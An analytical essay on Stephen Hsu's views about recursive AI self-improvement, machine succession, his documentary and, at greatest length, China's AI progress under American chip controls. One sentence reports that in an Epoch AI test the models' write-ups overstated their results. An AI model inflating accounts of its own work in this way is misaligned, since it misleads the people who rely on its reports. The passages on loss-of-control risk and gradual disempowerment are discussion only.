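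AI researchers can test an idea by training a new network and measuring how well it performs, a check that much theoretical physics lacks. Models that can't reliably judge their own ideas might therefore still improve AI by trying many of them, so Hsu's case for recursive self-improvement is stronger than his physics experiment suggests.

### How the forecast has fared

Hsu's two years run until July 2028, so the forecast is still open. In the meantime, mathematics provides a test of his early-warning signal.

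In July 2026, Hsu thought it was still an open question whether models could produce a completely new idea. That May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about points in a plane. Hsu described the disproof as combining known techniques from two distant areas of mathematics. He agreed with the mathematician Terence Tao that human researchers may mostly recombine ideas too.

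AI has since gone further. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. Decades of human work had brought the figure down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method behind the result, and OpenAI's paper includes a version of the exponent formalised in Lean. This is now a strong sign that RSI is near, if skill in mathematics is a sign of it at all.

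More direct tests are less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a training method that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Yet Fable had already helped someone find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the answer is extremely quick to verify. A new training method takes longer to verify, which may be why skill in mathematics has carried over so poorly to AI research.

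Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This fits Hsu's view that code is not the bottleneck. The laboratory's capability index had risen steadily, without the acceleration that he says would mark RSI. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called RSI a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, for AI that helps to build its successors. Hsu's standard is higher, and the October figures are better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark on whether anyone has met it.

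### Whether machines should succeed us

Hsu places himself between accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, and people who expect it to end in catastrophe. He thinks AI may supplant humans, but that this could still be a good future if our creations achieve great things.

Whether they would depends on what they wanted. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. Nick Land, a British philosopher who inspired much of accelerationism, rejects the thesis. He argues that a mind devoted to improving itself will outcompete one devoted to anything else, so the most powerful minds will value intelligence above all. Even if he is right about which minds will win, they might not value anything that people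 value.

Hsu met Land in Shanghai and later discussed the meeting with Matt Southey, who wrote a doctorate on Land, according to Play Podcasts' *Manifold*. Hsu has raised Land's ideas without committing to them. When he interviewed Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist known as Beff Jezos, he said "one could argue" that the universe naturally evolves towards greater intelligence, and called this a Landian perspective. He then gave the opposing view of people who worry about AI, who might not care how much better their replacements were because, if humans disappear, "nothing can compensate me for that".

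Bostrom made a stronger objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), which does not rest on loyalty to our own species. Machines might build a civilisation full of marvels in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits. Great achievements are therefore not enough to make the future good. Verdon told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that a civilisation's progress is better measured by how much free energy (energy available to do work) it captures. Bostrom's civilisation could score very well on that measure even though nobody in it is conscious.

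### *Machine God* and the question of a pause

Hsu can imagine a future run by machines being good, but he has done a lot of unpaid work to warn people about it. He and his colleagues renamed their documentary from *Dreamers and Doomers* to *Machine God*, partly because people in Berkeley who fear AI found "doomer" insulting. He told Verdon that the film had become "doomer-ish" and jokingly blamed his colleagues' pessimism.

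Hsu wanted partly to record the San Francisco area on the eve of AGI, as Joan Didion had recorded San Francisco in the 1960s in an essay he admires. He also thinks that powerful people worry about the wrong things, such as the environmental cost of data centres or their children's job prospects, and do not understand RSI, existential risk or gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they hand more and more important decisions to AI. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every machine did exactly as it was told. When seeking funding on Manifund, the filmmakers said they would consider the project a failure if it did not sway public opinion or lead more people to work on AI safety.

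In episode 120 of Manifold, Hsu and his fellow filmmakers discussed a plea for a pause and the reasons for slowing AI down. In his July 2026 episode, he asked for more public attention to the risks, something he thought both accelerationists and their opponents could support. Neither that episode nor the Manifund appeal called for a pause.

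## Hsu on China's AI capability and American chip controls

Hsu thinks competition between the United States and China will matter more than anything else in world affairs for the next 20 years or so. He believes China will stay near the frontier of AI despite American chip controls, and he bases this largely on what people in China have told him.

### Talent at Tsinghua

After a trip in early 2026, Hsu called Tsinghua University in Beijing the toughest in China to get into. Within it are three special classes of about 100 students each. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau's class takes students for about eight years, up to a doctorate in mathematics or theoretical physics. The computer scientist Andrew Yao's class now leans heavily towards AI. The third, for physics and engineering, is named after Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, who built China's missile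 programme after the US accused him of being a communist. (The podcast's transcript calls him "Chen Sun".)

In June 2026 Hsu recorded an episode at Tsinghua with three Americans who study or work there. One of them, Justin, a doctoral student in AI, said that before the pandemic 90 to 100 percent of the Yao class went to the US for a doctorate or a job, and that 50 to 60 percent do now. By his figures, the number who stay in a class of 100 has risen from at most ten to 40 or 50 a year.

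Hsu had discussed such losses that January with Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book about China as a state run by engineers. Hsu said China may have an overwhelming advantage in talent if it loses only 10 percent of its ablest people, but he was less sure what would happen if it lost half. The share of the Yao class that China loses is still closer to half than to 10 percent, though it is falling. Wang cited research in which about 90 percent of a group of leading AI researchers in the US had stayed there.

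Justin also thought that most frontier research still happens in America and that Chinese theoretical work is well behind. Hsu had heard similar complaints from physicists in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. They told him that promotion depends on paper and citation counts, and that senior professors push their own former students ahead of everyone else. Hsu called this a "mafia" system and said it is spreading in the West too. He thinks it holds back new concepts in basic science but does little harm to applied science or large experiments, and most current AI research is closer to those.

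### Firms, universities and the state

Hsu finds that Chinese universities have much closer ties to industry than American ones. At Tsinghua he saw a tennis-playing robot that an academic group had built with a local company, and met undergraduates who had already raised money for start-ups, sometimes on a professor's recommendation. He told Wang that most Stanford academics are locked out of frontier work because it happens inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

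In *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou*, Hsu said that the Chinese state sets some priorities from the top, but that any part of the economy is "insanely competitive" up close. Lou, a venture investor, had been to a drone fair in Shenzhen where every niche seemed to have 200 firms making the same thing. Wang agrees, and likes a chart by the China analyst Kyle Chan that shows how far China's big technology companies have moved into each other's businesses.

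Competition of this kind is good for customers and bad for profits, and Hsu recognizes that this could be a weakness for China in AI. He told his guests at Tsinghua that about a tenth as much money flows into AI in China as in America. He suggested that letting the winner keep a monopoly attracts more capital and might be the better system for reaching AGI first. Alex, a professor in the same conversation, added that Chinese firms hesitate to build a product before someone else has shown that people will pay for it. His example was Anthropic, which led with a complete coding tool even though he thought Alibaba's Qwen model was about as good at coding.

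The state makes up for some of this. Under a programme called East Data, West Compute, it puts data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. In January 2025 Hsu said he had discussed the planning with "very high level people" in China, and that the government was working with the main AI companies to make sure they had enough computing power.

### The argument that chip controls backfired

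In November 2024, Hsu recorded an episode at the end of a three-week trip to China. He said the scientists, investors and business people he met there all showed "quiet confidence" that nothing America did would stop China's rise. They accepted that China might need years to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which ASML is not allowed to sell to it, but they were not very worried.

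Hsu called the controls stupid, for two reasons. Before them, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy Chinese equipment while better foreign machines were on sale, and Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips. By cutting off the foreign supply, Washington gave domestic suppliers customers, money and a common purpose. Hsu also thought the Biden administration had misjudged the timing by believing AGI was so close that a short delay would leave China permanently behind.

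The second reason matters more than Hsu suggests. On his account, controls give the US a lead for some years but leave it facing a stronger rival afterwards. That makes them a bad policy if AGI is decades away, and perhaps a good one if AGI arrives before the rival has caught up. In January 2026 Hsu told Wang that recursive self-improvement was probably five to ten years off, but by July he thought it possible within a year or two. If the July forecast is right, AI could start improving itself while Chinese companies are still short of advanced chips, which is roughly what the policy's designers hoped for.

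Hsu has not addressed this directly. He came closest in the July episode, when he claimed that scarcity of both chips and capital has made Chinese models more efficient. But an efficient company with few chips would still gain from having more, and would gain most if AI were running its own experiments.

His evidence from the trip is also hard to assess, because he spoke to people who had reason to sound confident and said much of what he learned about SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was confidential.

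### DeepSeek and the factor of thirty

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hsu said it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best widely available model. He estimated that DeepSeek used perhaps one thirtieth of the computing power that American laboratories needed for training, and that R1 cost about one thirtieth as much to run as o1.

The training figure is hard to support. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.79 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the "less than $6 million" that Hsu quoted, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Meta used about 30.8 million GPU hours on H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported. OpenAI has never published the figure for o1, so outsiders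 can't calculate the ratio Hsu gave.

Hsu's figure for running costs matches the ratio of OpenAI's price to DeepSeek's. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1. But prices include profit, and OpenAI had little competition for o1 until R1 appeared. The day after Hsu's episode, OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40, about twice DeepSeek's price.

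R1 was still a remarkable achievement for a company of about 200 people, and Hsu was right that many Americans had underestimated Chinese laboratories. He went further and said there was now "kind of no gap". In a Hoover Institution discussion, Amy Zegart said R1 replicated OpenAI's best model with less money and computing power. She concluded that the race was to adopt AI, not to invent it. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because the follower knows it can be done.

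Hsu's guest in that episode, the AI engineer TP Huang, had tried DeepSeek's V3 on legal and financial documents and found it 90 to 95 percent as good as GPT-4o. Hsu's own company, SuperFocus, was also testing whether it could switch to V3. He thought there might be a huge shift from OpenAI to open-weight models within six months. He also mocked Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, as part of an "AI infrastructure grift", since cheaper models ought to need fewer chips. But lower prices so far seem to have led people to use far more AI, as Hsu's own figures from 2026 suggest.

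### Cheap tokens and trillion-dollar companies

By July 2026, Hsu's example of a cheap Chinese model was Z.ai's GLM 5.2. He rated it slightly below the best American models at programming and long tasks but said it was much cheaper to run. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of Chinese technology news, reported that GLM 5.2 had ranked first on certain benchmarks and that DeepSeek's V4 performed comparably to GPT-5.5 on many tasks. A software company can now save money by sending easy jobs to a Chinese model and hard ones to an American model.

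Hsu saw signs of this on OpenRouter, a platform that lets customers choose among models from many companies. Its traffic had grown enormously, and Chinese models accounted for most of the recent growth, while token volume from American models was roughly flat. Last Week in AI reported that Chinese open models accounted for over 30 percent of the platform's weekly tokens that summer.

Hsu warned that tokens are not money, because American models might cost five or ten times as much per token. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens, 30 million of them Chinese, at $10 per million for American models and $1 for Chinese ones. Then suppose Chinese use doubles:

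| | Tokens before | Tokens after | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 70 million | 70 million | $700 | $700 |
| Chinese models | 30 million | 60 million | $30 | $60 |
| Chinese share | 30% | 46% | 4% | 8% |

All the growth in this example goes to Chinese models, yet American companies still take 92 percent of the revenue. The greater danger to them is pressure on prices. If they halved their prices to keep their customers, they would lose $350 in revenue, far more than the $30 the Chinese companies gained.

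Hsu bases his advice to investors on that danger. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to sell shares at valuations of about $1 trillion each. If Chinese competitors capture much of the expected growth, he said, OpenAI might be worth $300 billion, and buyers would be paying about three times what the company was worth. He offered this as a possibility and didn't calculate either company's future profits.

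OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market because it attracts developers who like to switch models, while many large customers buy directly from the laboratories. But there is other evidence that American companies are adopting Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to pay the Chinese developer, so OpenAI can lose a sale even when no Chinese company makes one.

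The American laboratories' revenue has held up very well so far. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. If each company were valued at $1 trillion, investors would be paying 20 times revenue. At $300 billion each, they would be paying six times revenue. The lower valuation would make sense if competition were about to destroy the companies' profit margins. Hsu has shown how that could happen, but there is no sign of it yet in the revenue figures.

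### Did the controls slow China down?

Like Hsu, Wang, who covered the controls as an analyst in China, has argued that they will stimulate the country's technological self-sufficiency in the long run. China is pushing for domestic chips. Hsu told Huang that iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions since 2019, had trained a competitive model entirely on Huawei hardware, and he took this as proof that Chinese firms could keep pace without Nvidia.

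Huawei has found it harder to raise output than Huang expected. He estimated that Huawei would sell about 1.5 million AI chips to Chinese companies in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Kessler had reason to give a low number, but Huang's estimate was more than seven times as high. Quality was also a problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's.

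Chinese developers have said that they want more computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its late 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. When Hsu asked his guests at Tsinghua whether Chinese researchers all wished for more Nvidia chips, they said that was fair. Justin added that money is the main limit for start-ups, so lifting the controls would not close the whole gap.

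The controls have also been incomplete. Huang described the smuggling of H100s as well known, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip. China's progress is therefore better evidence of what its companies can do under partial controls than of what a strict ban would have done.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models has stayed fairly small. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In July, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, wrote that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed that open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. These comparisons leave out unreleased models.

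Chinese developers may be catching up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, in this case an American one. DeepSeek openly used R1's output to improve smaller open models. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Hsu can't treat a small gap as proof that chips matter little, because Chinese companies would be benefiting from computing power American companies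 paid for.

AI may also eventually weaken the controls by writing faster software for Huawei's chips, which would let China get more out of the chips it has. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described tests of how well AI models can write such software. Anthropic's own Opus 5 did best, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came third.

Hsu is probably right that the controls strengthened China's chip industry. If he also means that the controls did not hold back China's AI companies, the evidence is against him, since those companies say they were held back. Both effects can be real, because a chip shortage hurts AI developers immediately, while new factories take years to build.

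### Is China racing for AGI?

The essayist Gwern Branwen thought Hsu's Shanghai episode showed that China was not racing for AGI. In his reading, Chinese science avoided daring leaps, nobody was spending on the scale of a Manhattan Project, and the "quiet confidence" was a belief that China could let others go first and catch up later.

Hsu replied online that Chinese institutions do pursue obvious prizes in a coordinated way, including AI and semiconductors. He said government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI and ASI. He said people could call him a China hawk, since he had been predicting an unavoidable rivalry for more than a decade, but he thought his picture of the country was more realistic than most hawks'.

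Hsu and Gwern disagree less than it seems. Hsu had said in Shanghai that China might "not fully catch up" but would not fall far behind. Gwern's description of a fast follower fits a country that plans carefully to stay close to the leader without trying to get there first. But Gwern went too far if he took the absence of a crash programme for a lack of interest.

Beijing's published plans mostly concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Wang thinks China's strength lies in patiently building industrial capacity, and warns Americans against "magical thinking" about superintelligence. But Liang says DeepSeek's goal is AGI, so at least one leading company is aiming for it whatever the state's priorities are. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a conversation with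 Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Mallaby says the contest is over computing power. China is well behind by that measure.

### Why AI doom puzzles people in China

While making his documentary, Hsu told people in China about the Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity. He had to spend minutes explaining what a "doomer" was, and some listeners wondered whether such people were neurotic. Hsu suggested that the Chinese may have thought less about AI's long-term effects, or that they may trust technology more because income per person has grown almost tenfold in about 30 years and they credit science for it. He drew a comparison with nuclear power, which frightened Americans but which China is building faster than the rest of the world combined.

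Surveys support the second explanation. In an Ipsos poll published in 2024, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The first explanation doesn't fit China's senior scientists. Andrew Yao, whose class Hsu admires, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which warns that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. A Chinese government framework for AI safety, revised in September 2025, also lists loss of control among the risks. Hsu was mostly describing students, investors and engineers, but the people who would negotiate for China may see the danger differently.

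Hsu led the Chinese team in a war game at Tate Modern in London, against an American team under the retired general Stanley McChrystal. When AI in the game began to improve itself, the two sides agreed to slow down and to let each other's scientists inspect their laboratories. Hsu told Wang that the game's designers had tried to make it realistic, but the people filming it were hoping for a happy ending.
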